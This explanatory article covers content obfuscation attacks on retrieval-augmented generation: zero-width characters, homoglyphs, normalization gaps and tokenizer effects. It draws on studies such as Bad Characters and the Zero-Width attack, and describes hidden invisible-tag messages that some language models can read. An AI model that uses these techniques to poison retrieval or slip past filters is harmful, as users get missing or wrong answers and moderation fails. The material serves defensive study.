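# Content obfuscation attacks on document text in retrieval-augmented generation

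## How a document becomes the text a model reads

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), software searches a collection of documents for passages relevant to a question and gives them to a language model along with the question. The model can then answer using material that wasn't in its training data. Customer-support assistants and search tools for company wikis commonly work this way.

The model in a retrieval-augmented generation system usually receives characters that a program extracted from a file, rather than the page itself, and those characters can differ from what a person reads on the screen. Content obfuscation attacks exploit this difference by altering text already in a document so that software reads it differently from a person. The attacker may insert characters that take up no space (zero-width characters), replace letters with look-alikes from other alphabets (homoglyphs),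 add accents and similar marks (diacritics), store characters in a different order from the one displayed (bidirectional reordering), or change the text's appearance so that image-reading software misreads it (OCR poisoning).

Suppose a shop's returns policy contains the sentence "Refunds are paid within 30 days" and a customer asks the shop's AI assistant, "When are refunds paid?" Several programs process the sentence before the assistant answers.

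### From the file to plain text

A computer stores the sentence as 32 numbers, one for each letter, digit, space and full stop. Unicode, the standard that nearly all software uses for text, assigns every character a number called a code point, which people write in hexadecimal after "U+". The capital R is U+0052, the e after it is U+0065, and the digit 3 is U+0033. To display the sentence, software looks up the code points in a font, which is a collection of shapes called glyphs, and draws the matching glyphs. People read the glyphs, while programs that search or copy the text work with the code points.

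Code points and the characters a reader sees do not match one to one. The Cyrillic letter е (U+0435) looks identical to the Latin e in most fonts but has a different code point. The zero-width space (U+200B) is invisible. Other invisible code points make software display part of a line from right to left. They are intended for Arabic and Hebrew but also work on English text.

File formats store code points in different places. An HTML page holds them between its tags. A DOCX file is a ZIP archive of XML files, with the body text in one file and headers, footnotes and comments in others. A PDF consists largely of instructions to draw glyphs at specified positions. Its text layer is the set of characters a program can extract without analyzing its pixels. A scanned page may have only an image and no text layer.

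The data loader, also called a parser, turns the file into plain text, which can differ from what a person sees even when every character in the file is ordinary. Li (2026), in *When File Ingestion Misleads Language Models*, breaks this step into three decisions for Office files: which parts of the file to read, whether to apply the display rules that go with them, and in what order to write out content that the page arranges in two dimensions. Ignoring the display rules can change a figure a thousandfold. In Li's example, a spreadsheet cell holds 1,000,000 but has a number format that makes Excel show $1,000, and widely used extractors return 1,000,000. Across ten extractors, Li found 19 kinds of location in Office files where at least one extractor returned text that a person cannot see, and 12 where at least one dropped text that a person can see.

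If a page has no text layer, the loader needs optical character recognition (OCR), which identifies characters by their shapes in an image. Like a human reader, OCR works from glyphs, so it never receives invisible characters and usually reads a Cyrillic е as a Latin e. It also makes mistakes, such as reading the digit 0 as the letter O. A designer could ignore text layers and run OCR on every page, or give page images to a model that accepts them. But Li estimates that this costs about 100 times as much as extracting the text, if a vision-language model reads the rendered pages.

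### From plain text to an answer

*Confundo* (2026), a study of poisoning attacks under practical conditions, describes how software usually cuts a document's text into chunks of limited size and builds the search index from them. This hampers an attacker who plants a long passage, because the passage can be split between chunks. It does little against a changed letter in "Refunds", since the chunk that contains the word also contains the change.

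The software may normalize the text, which means converting equivalent character sequences to one form. For example, Unicode can represent é as a single code point, U+00E9, or as an e followed by a combining accent, U+0065 U+0301, and without normalization a search for one would miss the other. The NFC rule set converts the pair to the single code point. NFKC does the same and also replaces variants that exist for compatibility with older encodings, so the single character ﬁ becomes a plain f and i. Neither rule set removes a zero-width space, and neither changes a Cyrillic е, which is a letter of another alphabet rather than a variant of the Latin e. Some pipelines normalize in the loader, some in the tokenizer, and others not at all.

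A tokenizer then cuts the text into units from a fixed vocabulary, each with its own number, and the model processes those numbers. One common method, byte pair encoding, builds the vocabulary from a large sample of text. It starts from single characters or bytes and repeatedly joins the two neighbouring units that occur together most often. Frequent words such as "are" and "days" tend to end up as single units, and rarer words as two or three pieces. If a Cyrillic е replaces the Latin e in "Refunds", the joins learned from Latin spelling no longer apply across that letter, and the tokenizer splits the word into smaller, less familiar pieces.

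The effect of an altered character depends on the tokenizer. *Bad Characters* (Boucher, Shumailov and colleagues, 2021) describes models that replace any unit outside their vocabulary with a single "unknown" token, which erases the original text. Many current tokenizers instead fall back on bytes, which preserve the character's identity, but in a form that rarely appeared in the model's training data. A RAG system also tends to tokenize the text twice, with one tokenizer for the search and a different one for the answer, so a change can spoil the search even if the answering model can read the sentence without difficulty.

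The search itself comes in two main forms. In dense retrieval an embedding model converts each chunk into an embedding, a list of often several hundred numbers, and the index stores the lists. The same model converts the customer's question, and the system ranks the chunks by how closely their lists point in the question's direction. The usual measure is the cosine

cos(q, d) = (q · d) / (‖q‖ ‖d‖),

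where q is the embedding of the question and d that of the chunk. Sparse retrieval works from words: the index records which chunks contain which words, and a chunk scores for each word that it shares with the question, with rare words counting more. The policy sentence shares "refunds", "are" and "paid" with "When are refunds paid?" Put the Cyrillic е in and the first of those matches disappears, because the index now holds a word that no customer will type. The other two remain. Whether the sentence still comes up depends on how many other chunks compete with it.

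The system places the few best chunks in a prompt with the question, and the language model writes that refunds arrive within 30 days. No step after the loader goes back to the page, so the chunker, the tokenizers, the index and the model all depend on the loader's output for the document's content.

### What counts as content obfuscation

*The Hidden Threat in Plain Text* (Castagnaro, Salviati and colleagues, 2025) introduced the term content obfuscation for an attack on data loaders, alongside content injection, which adds text that software reads but a person does not see. Li's notation helps to distinguish the two. Let f be a file, E(f) the text that a loader extracts from it, and H(f) what a person sees on opening it. (Li adds an index to H for the application, because Word and LibreOffice may show the same file differently.) Let f′ be the file after an attack. In both attacks, H(f′)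 reads the same as H(f), but E(f′) differs from E(f). Injection leaves the original sentence unchanged in E(f′) and adds text elsewhere, whereas after obfuscation a search of E(f′) for the original string fails.

| Change to the policy | A person reads | The loader returns | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyrillic е in "Refunds" | Refunds are paid within 30 days. | The sentence with U+0435 in place of U+0065 | Content obfuscation |
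| Extra sentence in type of size zero | Refunds are paid within 30 days. | The sentence, then "Refunds are paid within 90 days." | Content injection |
| "30" retyped as "90" | Refunds are paid within 90 days. | Refunds are paid within 90 days. | Visible falsehood |
| Slip of the typist | Refnuds are paid within 30 days. | Refnuds are paid within 30 days. | Typing error |
| Slip of the OCR software | Refunds are paid within 30 days. | Refunds are paid within 3O days. | Scanning error |

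"Reads the same" here includes text that looks odd but that a person will still read as the same words, such as a word with accents piled on its letters.

Most research on RAG poisoning has studied visible falsehoods. *Unique Security and Privacy Threats of Large Language Models* (Wang, 2024) summarises an attack by Zou and colleagues in which the attacker writes texts about a chosen subject that lead the model to a wrong answer. Anyone who knows the subject can spot the falsehoods by reading those texts, but reading the obfuscated policy doesn't expose the attack, because the page is correct.

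Attackers can also use typing errors. Wang describes an attack by Cho and colleagues that adds typing errors to a knowledge base, using a genetic algorithm to choose the ones that most harm retrieval and the answers. Such errors affect the tokenizer similarly to obfuscation, but they are visible, so a proofreader can catch them.

Scanning errors are harder to fit into the definition. In the last row of the table, the person and the software read different things, just as they would after OCR poisoning. The two cases differ only in intent, which can't be seen in the extracted text. The same is true of the stray invisible characters that word processors and web pages leave in legitimate documents. A detector can therefore report that the characters differ from the page, but someone has to judge why.

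Usage in the literature varies. *Illusions of Relevance* (2025) uses "content injection" for inserting queries, keywords or whole sentences into passages to fool retrievers, whether or not a person can see them. Font poisoning has features of both obfuscation and injection. The attacker supplies a custom font that draws one letter for the code point of another, so the page can display any text in place of the text it stores. Castagnaro and colleagues class this as both, according to a secondhand account in *Research Foundation*, a documentation page for the security testing tool hemlock.

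The swapped letter in "Refunds" is the hardest case to describe as poisoning, because the sentence remains true after the change and contains no new claim or instruction to the model. MITRE's *RAG Poisoning*, an entry in a widely used catalogue of attacks on AI systems, describes injecting malicious content and gives as examples false or misleading information, prompt injections and false entries. A true sentence with one foreign letter fits none of these examples comfortably, although it fits the entry's broader phrase about placing manipulated documents where a RAG system will index them. Yet if the change pushes the sentence out of the search results, the customer gets no answer or gets one from an outdated page, just as if someone had deleted the line. The definition above covers this case because it depends on whether the two readings differ, not on whether the text is true.

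Swapping a single letter may often have no effect, because the embedding may barely move or "paid" may be enough to retrieve the chunk. Li accounts for this by distinguishing a divergence between E(f) and H(f) from an attack, which exploits a divergence that changes the answer to someone's task. By these definitions, a swapped letter that changes no answer is a divergence but not an attack.

Some evidence suggests that such changes can affect retrieval. *Fact-Saboteurs* (2022), a study of fact-checking systems that retrieve evidence, put invisible and look-alike characters in the evidence texts. The changes often fell on the words most important to the claim, such as names and main verbs, so they also affected the later search. The attack used an optimisation algorithm and an older language model to help choose its changes, and it could make several per text, so the result does not show that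 changing one arbitrary letter is enough to affect retrieval.

### The attacker's position and aims

The attacker can add a document to the collection or edit one that is already there, but has no access to the model. *DenialRAG* (2026) lists the model's weights, the system prompt, the retriever's parameters and the infrastructure as off limits in attacks of this kind. It also lists ordinary ways to introduce text, including Wikipedia edits, web pages indexed by a search system, company wikis, shared documentation and material imported from third parties. *RAG Security and Privacy* (2025) classifies adversaries by their access to the model and to the data. Under that scheme, this attacker has access only to the data.

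Obfuscation, unlike planting a false text, requires the attacker to control the copy that the system indexes. An attacker who hides the refund sentence can still fail if the collection contains a clean copy elsewhere. The document's own author is therefore in the strongest position. A supplier who submits a contract, or a company that files its accounts, can alter the characters without breaking into anything. Li adds that the risk is greatest when the person who inspects a file is not the one who acts on the model's output, as when a manager approves a document and a colleague later asks an assistant about it.

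An attacker may want to hide a passage. Boucher and colleagues imagine a dishonest company that masks bad news in its financial filings so that stock analysts' specialist search engines fail to find it, while the printed filing still discloses everything it should.

Changing what a passage says is harder. The software has to end up with a different statement that still makes sense, such as "within 80 days", and most changes to characters damage a word without turning it into another. Numbers are easier to change because almost any string of digits is valid, so reordering or an OCR error can turn one figure into another.

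The attacker may also want only to make the passage or the system unusable. Enough invisible characters will turn a chunk into noise or make it slow to process. *Machine Against the RAG* (2024) describes another method, in which "blocker" documents keep the system from answering once it has retrieved them.

### From "Bad Characters" to data loaders

Spammers and phishers used these tricks before researchers tried them on language models. *Fall of Giants* (2021) describes a 2018 campaign in which attackers broke up malicious links with zero-width characters to get past Office 365's filters, and then tests such characters against commercial text-analysis services. *Bad Characters*, published two months later, covers a wider range of four classes of change: invisible characters, homoglyphs, reorderings, and deletions, in which a backspace character hides a preceding character while both stay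 in the stored text.

Boucher and colleagues tested eight models, five open and three commercial, as black boxes, using only their output. The tasks were translation, detecting toxic comments, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, finding names in text, and classifying emotion. A search algorithm tried changes at different places in each text and kept the most damaging ones, with a budget of zero to five changes per text. Their main result is that one change could significantly reduce a vulnerable model's performance and that three could functionally break most models.

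Invisible characters had no effect on three of the models, the ones for toxic comments, names and emotion, probably because their tokenizers discarded such characters or because the training data had contained them. When the attackers aimed for a particular wrong label, five changes succeeded in up to 80% of cases on the sentence-pair task, where about 33% would have succeeded with no changes. The success rate for names was 90.2%, but a single mislabelled unit anywhere in the output counted as success. The study did not measure search, so the example of the company with the masked filings remained untested. All of the models predate today's large language models, so the study is good evidence that the gap between code points and glyphs is exploitable but weak evidence about how wide it is now. Its four classes are still a routine test in garak, a program that probes language models for weaknesses,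 which puts the altered characters in the prompt.

Boucher and colleagues, too, fed their altered strings directly to the models. An attacker on a RAG system has to put the characters in a file first, and the loader may drop or repair them. Castagnaro and colleagues studied this problem in a July 2025 paper for AISec, a workshop on AI and security. They tested five loaders with DOCX, HTML and PDF files and reported that 74.4% of attacks succeeded. They then tested six complete RAG systems.

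They also set out a taxonomy of nine poisoning attacks, classified by damage rather than technique. Going by hemlock's list, five of the nine leave a system working badly or not at all: a failed pipeline, overloaded reasoning, and output that is unreadable, empty or vague. Three produce wrong answers, through injected bias, distorted facts or outdated knowledge, and the ninth discloses sensitive data. According to hemlock, the nine map onto the three properties that computer security traditionally protects: confidentiality, integrity and availability. Judging by the attacks' names, obfuscation suits some better than others. It can plausibly cause unreadable output, or an answer from outdated knowledge when the system doesn't retrieve the current passage. Bias injection seems to require new text, and therefore content injection.

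Between 2021 and 2025, the list of techniques lost deletions and gained diacritics. Deletions were never well suited to documents. Boucher and colleagues noted that most systems do not copy deleted text to the clipboard, and XML 1.0, the format inside a DOCX file, forbids the backspace character. The code repository for the 2025 paper, Pajola's *PhantomText Toolkit*, lists diacritics under obfuscation with zero-width characters, homoglyphs and bidirectional reordering, and hemlock's summary of the paper adds OCR poisoning as a fifth technique.

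## Zero-width characters

Unicode contains dozens of zero-width characters. Research on attacks that use them mentions four most often:

| Code point | Name | Ordinary use |
|---|---|---|
| U+200B | Zero-width space | Marks a place where a line may break |
| U+200C | Zero-width non-joiner | Keeps neighbouring letters from connecting |
| U+200D | Zero-width joiner | Connects letters, or combines emoji into one picture |
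| U+FEFF | Zero-width no-break space | Shows the byte order at the start of a file |

Code points identify these characters more reliably than names, which sources sometimes mix up. *Fall of Giants* mistakenly calls U+200C the joiner, and the documentation of *zwtext*, a tool for hiding data in text, swaps the names of U+200C and U+200D. Some researchers also use variation selectors, a set of 256 invisible characters that select how the preceding character is drawn, for example as a black-and-white or colour emoji.

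### Why Unicode has them

Persian spelling depends on U+200C, the zero-width non-joiner. In *mi-khāham* ("I want"), the prefix *mi-* is part of the same word as the verb but shouldn't connect to it. Arabic script joins letters automatically, so typing the two parts together would connect them, and typing a space would make them two words. Putting a non-joiner between them keeps the letters unconnected without splitting the word.

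In Devanagari, the script of Hindi, a font normally merges the consonants क (U+0915) and ष (U+0937) into one compound letter when a vowel-cancelling sign, U+094D, stands between them. Adding U+200D after the sign makes the font draw a half-form of the first consonant instead, and adding U+200C keeps both consonants whole. Sinhala uses U+200D in the "Sri" of Sri Lanka, and the word looks wrong without it. U+200D also combines emoji, so a woman (U+1F469) and a laptop (U+1F4BB) with U+200D between them appear as one picture of a woman at a computer.

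Thai and Khmer are written without spaces between words, so writers and software use U+200B to show where a line may break. U+FEFF, the byte order mark, often ends up in the middle of a text by accident when a program joins two files without removing the mark from the start of the second.

Software that serves many languages can't treat every zero-width character as an error. Dilworth (2026), in *Occluded Oculus*, a study of ways to disguise a text's author, notes that inserting them is practical only where platforms keep these characters for legitimate purposes, and that platforms increasingly do so as they add languages.

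### The refund sentence with zero-width spaces

Inserting a U+200B between each pair of letters in "Refunds" takes the word from seven code points to 13.

| | Code points in "Refunds" |
|---|---|
| Before | U+0052 U+0065 U+0066 U+0075 U+006E U+0064 U+0073 |
| After | U+0052 U+200B U+0065 U+200B U+0066 U+200B U+0075 U+200B U+006E U+200B U+0064 U+200B U+0073 |

The sentence grows from 32 code points to 38, but a person still reads "Refunds are paid within 30 days." A reader may notice "Refunds" split across two lines without a hyphen, because U+200B permits a line break. In many editors, the cursor also stops at each invisible character, so it seems to stick when someone moves through the word with the arrow keys.

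The change is much larger for a tokenizer. UTF-8, the usual way of storing Unicode as bytes, uses one byte for each letter of "Refunds" and three for each U+200B. Google's ByT5 model treats every byte as a token, so its token count for the word rises from 7 to 25.

Byte pair encoding, which most current models use, can't apply its learned joins to the altered word, because an invisible character separates each letter from the next. Zhuo, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *On the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbations*, show this with variation selectors in tests on Qwen3, a family of open models from Alibaba, and several others. With one selector after each letter, "the" becomes six tokens: three letters and three selectors. If Qwen3's tokenizer handles U+200B in the same way, "Refunds" becomes 13 tokens:

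R · e · f · u · n · d · s

Each dot stands for a zero-width space (U+200B). A tokenizer without a token for this character would fall back on its bytes, and the token count could reach 25, as in ByT5.

Few tokenizers ignore invisible characters. *Data Provenance Auditing of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models with a Text-Preserving Technique* (2025) tested ten tokenizers and found that only one, the one for Google's T5-small, ignored any of these characters, and it ignored six. The tokens that invisible characters add also change the passage's embedding, which attackers can exploit to promote or hide a passage, as in RAG-Pull, an attack on code assistants.

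### When software works with whole words

Sparse retrieval and many older language systems work with whole words, and for them a single U+200B can be enough. Suppose an attacker puts one in the middle of "Refunds", giving "Ref·unds". There are three common outcomes:

| What the software does | Words it keeps from "Ref·unds are paid" | Does "refunds" still match? |
|---|---|---|
| Drops the character | refunds, are, paid | Yes |
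| Treats the word as unknown | an unknown-word token, are, paid | No |
| Splits the word | ref, unds, are, paid | No |

Some systems discard an unknown word instead of replacing it with a token. In an example from Pajola's conference slides for *Fall of Giants*, a zero-width character in "love" reduces "I love you" to "I you". A search index without a fixed vocabulary may store "Ref·unds" as a new word. In either case, the customer's search for "refunds" misses it.

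Whether a word splits depends on the software's rules for finding words. Unicode's standard rules put a boundary at U+200B but keep U+200C and U+200D inside the word. The default setting in scikit-learn, a widely used Python library, keeps only runs of two or more letters or digits. It turns "Ref·unds" into "ref" and "unds", but keeps nothing when a zero-width space separates every letter, because each run is a single letter.

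### The Zero-Width attack

In 2021, Luca Pajola and Mauro Conti of the University of Padua tested this weakness on commercial services and named the technique the Zero-Width attack, or ZeW. They identified 24 usable characters. As a case study, they took hateful tweets, used a free sentiment tool to find the negative words, and inserted zero-width spaces into those words. In one version, they put a single character in the middle of each word, and in the other, they put one between each pair of adjacent letters.

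They first attacked classifiers they had trained themselves and counted how many negative tweets were classified as positive. For a word-based neural network that discarded unknown words, the share rose from 6.9% to 37.8% when one zero-width character was inserted in each negative word. Inserting one between every pair of letters gave a similar 37.2%, because a single insertion already made the network discard the word. For a character-based network that mapped unfamiliar characters to an unknown token, the share rose from 7.6% to 12.5% with one insertion and to 21.3% with many, because each insertion added noise. The attack failed against a character-based network that discarded unfamiliar characters.

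Pajola and Conti then sent 1,094 altered sentences to 12 services from Amazon, Google, IBM and Microsoft. The attack affected 11 of them, eight severely. For the six services that rated toxicity, offensiveness or negative sentiment, the median scores on a scale from 0 to 1 were:

| Service | Original text | One character per negative word | One in every gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Perspective | 0.95 | 0.84 | 0.83 |
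| Microsoft Content Moderator | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.86 |
| Amazon Comprehend | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Google Cloud Natural Language | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| IBM Watson Natural Language Understanding | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.13 |
| Microsoft Text Analytics | 0.95 | 0.24 | 0.05 |

The other six were four translators and two IBM tools that analysed tone and personality. Pajola and Conti measured the damage to translations by comparing the output before and after the attack using BLEU, which scores how much phrases overlap and gives identical text a 1. With a zero-width character in every gap, the median score was 0.83 for Amazon and 0.34 for Microsoft. Google Translate rendered an altered "I wanna kill you" in Italian as "ti voglio bene", which means "I love you".

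Pajola and Conti hadn't aimed for that translation, and they list lack of control over the output as a limitation of the attack. The results also date from 2021, and the researchers could only guess at how the services tokenized text.

### What later tests found

Search engines had the same weakness. Boucher and colleagues searched Google for "The meaning of life" and got about 990 million results. Before they reported the problem, the same phrase with 250 zero-width joiners in it returned none. They altered the query, but a word index can also miss a match when the extra characters are in the document.

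Phone spam filters were still vulnerable in 2026. In *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS*, Salman, Islam and colleagues (2026) first checked that invisible characters survive delivery to an Android phone and an iPhone, over both SMS and its successor, RCS. They then tested three filtering apps on altered spam. Detection fell from 89.6% to 42.6% in Mezo, from 78.5% to 45.2% in SMS Shield, and from 79.3% to 46.3% in VeroSMS.

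The open models in the same study differed widely. One based on RoBERTa dropped from 99.7% to 17.6%, while one based on DistilBERT fell only from 97.7% to 91.3%. BERT-family tokenizers normally delete zero-width characters before looking up words, while RoBERTa's keeps them, which probably explains much of the gap. This tokenizer difference can't explain all the results, because another BERT model fell from 78.3% to 55.6%.

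Large language models can often read text that the tokenizer has broken into letters. When Zhuo and colleagues gave Qwen3-32B school mathematics problems with every character as a separate token but no added noise, its accuracy fell only from 95.6% to 93.0%. Invisible characters did more damage. With one variation selector after every character, the accuracy of a related model, Qwen3-30B, fell from 95.6% to 57.5%, and with three it fell to 2.2%. DeepSeek-Reasoner was less affected, falling from 94.4% on clean text to 88.5% with one selector and 70.6% with three.

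Those figures probably overstate the effect of a repeated U+200B, because the researchers drew the selectors at random from all 256. When they repeated a single selector instead, Qwen3-30B kept 67.1% accuracy in its non-thinking mode. The attack was more effective on longer text. When the researchers added background text to the problems and altered that too, the model's accuracy in thinking mode fell from 57.5% to as little as 22.3%.

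*Antares-Smaug* (2026) found that placing a zero-width space after every character made a fine-tuned model miss 72% of the questions it would otherwise have answered correctly. Across 16 kinds of alteration, the loss in accuracy closely tracked the growth in token count, with rank correlations of 0.93 to 0.96 for the three models tested. An attacker who changes only "Refunds" adds about a dozen tokens to a passage that may contain hundreds, so a capable model that receives the passage will probably still read it correctly.

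How much a larger model helps is less clear. Zhuo and colleagues found that larger models within a family were consistently more robust. Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues (2025), in *TokSuite*, compared otherwise similar models of 300 million, one billion and seven billion parameters and found average relative losses of 26%, 26% and 22%. These averages cover many kinds of change, including spelling mistakes and mathematical formatting, and the models had far less training than commercial ones. The team also trained 14 models that differed only in their tokenizers, and concluded that the tokenizer matters more than size.

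### Invisible characters that carry a message

Zero-width characters can also encode information. UnicodeFYI's *Unicode Fundamentals* describes a watermark that gives each recipient's copy of a document a different invisible number, in which a U+200B at a given space in the text stands for 1 and its absence for 0. *zwtext* can hide any data by writing each byte as eight zero-width characters, with one code point for 0 and another for 1, and putting a marker at each end of the message. Hiding "90" takes 18 characters. The *Data Provenance Auditing* study also uses invisible characters as a watermark, so that the owner of a document can later check whether someone fine-tuned a model on it.

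*Silent Killers* includes tag characters (U+E0000 to U+E007F) in the zero-width set. Most of them correspond directly to ordinary keyboard characters, so a string of them can spell out an invisible sentence that some language models can read without a separate decoder.

Hidden messages of this kind are content injection. If one follows the full stop in "Refunds are paid within 30 days.", a search for that sentence still succeeds. In obfuscation, the inserted characters have no meaning, and their position inside a word makes the word hard to find. Replacing every U+200B in "Refunds" with U+200C would usually leave the word just as hard to find, but the same replacement would destroy a *zwtext* message. An attacker who places a hidden message between the letters of "Refunds" combines content injection with obfuscation.

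## Homoglyphs, or look-alike characters

An attacker can also make "Refunds" hard to find by replacing one of its letters with a homoglyph, a character that looks like another but has a different code point. The closest homoglyphs tend to come from related alphabets. Latin and Cyrillic both descend from Greek and kept some of the same letter shapes, so most fonts draw Latin e (U+0065) and Cyrillic е (U+0435) identically.

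Phishers use such letters to imitate web addresses, so the organisations that manage domain names have compared alphabets letter by letter. A table from IANA lists Latin a and c as identical to Cyrillic а (U+0430) and с (U+0441). ICANN (2021) has a separate list of pairs that are only similar, such as Latin b and the Cyrillic soft sign ь (U+044C), which a careful reader can tell apart.

Appearance doesn't always determine which group a pair belongs to. Many on ICANN's panel for the Latin alphabet thought that q and the Armenian letter գ (U+0563) should count as variants, which the domain system treats as the same character. But the panel had already made q a variant of another Armenian letter, զ (U+0566). Under the system's rules, two variants of one letter are also variants of each other, so the change would have made the two Armenian letters variants too. The panel put q and գ on the list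 of similar characters instead.

### Likeness and fonts

Capital I and lowercase l are easy to tell apart in a typeface with serifs and often identical in one without. The Cyrillic letters и (U+0438) and п (U+043F) are easy to tell from u and n in upright type, but their italic forms usually look like u and n. An attacker could therefore hide them in the word "Refunds" in an italic heading but not in upright text. If a font lacks a character, software takes the glyph from another font, and that letter may stand out because its weight or width is different.

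The Unicode blogger paultendo compared how similar characters look across fonts, using a distance score that is lower for closer matches. The closest Latin and Cyrillic pairs scored below 0.05. The Georgian letter ი (U+10D8) scored 0.39 against Latin o, but that comparison used only four fonts.

The Unicode Consortium publishes a list of look-alikes in a file called confusables.txt. Each line gives a character and the character or characters it resembles. One line maps Cyrillic с to Latin c, and another maps the Coptic letter ⲥ (U+2CA5) to the same c. According to the Consortium's *Unicode Security Mechanisms* (2025), the candidates came from programs that searched fonts for identical glyphs, from volunteers at companies such as Google, IBM and Microsoft, and from native speakers of various languages. The editors then compared the candidates in common fonts, including those that operating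 systems use in their menus, and removed pairs that always looked different at ordinary sizes.

Two characters on the list may therefore look alike in some fonts but different in the document being checked. Some pairs are listed only by inference, so if A resembles B and B resembles C, A and C are also listed as alike. The list also pairs the dotless Turkish ı with i, because the two look the same with an accent on top. A shorter file, intentional.txt, covers pairs that a type designer would probably draw identically, and it is the better guide to near-identical letters.

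The list is also incomplete. Version 17 didn't contain the Georgian ი, which paultendo has since submitted for review. The current edition, the Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Security Data (Confusables and Identifiers)* (2026), accompanies version 18 of the standard. Its notes for testers of that version, *BETA Unicode® 18.0.0*, describe corrections and additions drawn from a large backlog of public suggestions.

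### Replacing one letter of "Refunds"

Swapping the Latin e for a Cyrillic е changes one code point and leaves the word's length at seven:

| | Code points in "Refunds" | Bytes in UTF-8 |
|---|---|---|
| Before | U+0052 U+0065 U+0066 U+0075 U+006E U+0064 U+0073 | 52 65 66 75 6E 64 73 |
| After | U+0052 U+0435 U+0066 U+0075 U+006E U+0064 U+0073 | 52 D0 B5 66 75 6E 64 73 |

The last column also shows how the byte-based ByT5 divides the word: into seven tokens before the change and eight after.

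An attacker can't replace every Latin letter with a Cyrillic look-alike. The letters d and s have close counterparts, ԁ (U+0501) and ѕ (U+0455), but f has none, according to *Confusable Detection*, the documentation for the text-cleaning tool disarm.

With byte pair encoding, one swap can change more of the word than the swapped letter, because the tokenizer makes its joins in a fixed order of priority. Suppose that a tokenizer normally joins R, e and f into "Ref", and u, n, d and s into "unds". With the Cyrillic е in place, "Ref" can't form. The f is now free to join the letters on its right, and if the vocabulary contains "funds", the result is:

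| | Tokens |
|---|---|
| Latin e | Ref + unds |
| Cyrillic е | R + е + funds |

None of the original word's tokens remain, although six of its seven letters are unchanged. The exact pieces depend on which joins the tokenizer has learned. If "Refunds" is a single token in its vocabulary, swapping any letter for a look-alike prevents the tokenizer from producing that token. Most tokenizers of this kind split text into words before joining anything, so "are paid" keeps its usual tokens.

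Software that works with whole words doesn't split "Rеfunds", because the Cyrillic е is a letter, though it might split the word at a zero-width space. For example, scikit-learn's default setting cuts "Ref·unds" in two but keeps the homoglyph version whole.

### Does changing 10% of characters alter 70% of tokens?

In *SilverSpeak*, a study of how homoglyphs fool detectors of AI-written text, Creo and Pudasaini (2024) report that changing 10% of the characters in one example passage produced a 70% change in its tokenization. They analysed the passage with BLOOM-560m, a small open model, and their wording doesn't make clear whether the 70% counts tokens, words or characters. Papers on homoglyphs sometimes give the figure as a rule of thumb, that changing 10% of a text's characters changes its tokenization 70% of the time. Dilworth (2026), in *Hijacking Text Heritage*, presents it as a general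 research finding.

If it counts tokens, it is higher than simple arithmetic would suggest. When an attacker swaps each character with a probability of 10%, a token of k characters contains at least one swapped character with probability

1 − 0.9ᵏ.

That is 34% for a token of four characters and 52% for one of seven. Tokens would have to be about 11 characters long to reach 70%. Changes that spread within a word, as in the "funds" example, would explain some of the difference. The figure is best treated as describing one passage. It is of little use for judging the refund sentence, where a single swap changes only 3% of the characters.

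Creo and Pudasaini have better evidence that homoglyphs disrupt models. They ran seven AI-text detectors on five datasets, each with 1,000 human and 1,000 AI texts, and scored them with a coefficient that is 1 for perfect classification and 0 for no better than chance. The average score fell from 0.64 on the original texts to 0.17 when homoglyphs replaced 5% of the characters, and to −0.01 when they replaced every character that had a look-alike.

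Three of the detectors rely on perplexity, a measure of how surprising a language model finds a text:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ log p(tᵢ | t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁)),

where N is the number of tokens and p is the probability that the model gives each token after the ones before it. Creo and Pudasaini attribute the rise in perplexity to altered text having more tokens and less probable ones. The number of tokens can't raise perplexity by itself, because the formula divides by N. The lower probabilities do, since a Cyrillic letter in the middle of an English word is something the model has rarely seen.

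They also looked at embeddings inside ArguGPT, a detector built on RoBERTa. Before the attack, human and AI abstracts formed two separate clusters. With 10% of characters replaced, both kinds formed a single third cluster, away from the clean text. If a retrieval model behaves the same way, an altered passage could end up far from a question typed in ordinary characters. However, ArguGPT is a classifier, and the researchers didn't test retrieval.

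### What NFKC leaves alone

Software that normalizes text with NFKC removes some look-alikes. Unicode has several versions of the letter e that exist for special purposes, and NFKC turns them into the ordinary one:

| Character | Code point | After NFKC |
|---|---|---|
| Full-width ｅ, used in East Asian text | U+FF45 | e (U+0065) |
| Mathematical sans-serif 𝖾, used in formulas | U+1D5BE | e (U+0065) |
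| Cyrillic е | U+0435 | е (U+0435), unchanged |

Unicode doesn't treat Cyrillic letters as variants of Latin ones, because capitals that look the same can have different lowercase forms. The lowercase of Latin H is h, but the lowercase of the identical-looking Cyrillic Н (U+041D) is н. If NFKC merged the two capitals, it would corrupt ordinary Russian text.

Future versions of Unicode won't change this. The Unicode Consortium doesn't allow changes to a published character's normalization properties, because stored text and search indexes depend on them.

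NFKC and the list of confusables also conflict on some characters, because the list goes by what a character looks like and NFKC by what it means, as paultendo explains in *confusables.txt and NFKC disagree on 31 characters*. For example, the old-fashioned long s, ſ (U+017F), resembles an f, so the list maps it to f, but it is historically an s, so NFKC converts it to s. A tool that maps look-alikes to one form has to choose between such conflicting mappings.

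### Digits, mixed scripts and Cyrillic text

Digits also have look-alikes. The Cyrillic letter З (U+0417) resembles a 3, so an attacker can write "З0 days" and a search for "30" will miss it. Some digits from other writing systems are more dangerous, because they look like one number and stand for another. The Unicode Consortium gives the example of the Bengali digit four, ৪ (U+09EA), which resembles an 8. If a policy promised refunds within 80 days and an attacker replaced the 8 with this character, a person would still read 80, but Python's int() function would return 40. NFKC doesn't change the character. A language model might read the number as 80, as 40 or as neither.

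Digits can also pass for letters, as in "Circ1e", where the digit 1 replaces the letter "l". This substitution requires only an ordinary English keyboard, and an attacker, a careless typist and OCR software can all produce it.

Some names mix alphabets on purpose. Unicode's examples include Ωmega, HλLF-LIFE and Toys-Я-Us. People read the last one as "Toys R Us", but its middle letter is the Cyrillic Я (U+042F), so a search for the name with an R may fail. This isn't content obfuscation, because nobody has altered the text. The writer chose the Я and expects readers to notice it. A program that looks only for words with letters from two alphabets would flag this name along with the altered "Rеfunds".

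The same program could miss a word written entirely in look-alikes. A disguised "refunds" always mixes scripts because its f has to stay Latin, but every letter of "paid" has a Cyrillic counterpart: р (U+0440), а (U+0430), і (U+0456) and ԁ (U+0501). Since the disguised "paid" contains only Cyrillic letters, the substitution can be detected only by comparing the word with the English words around it.

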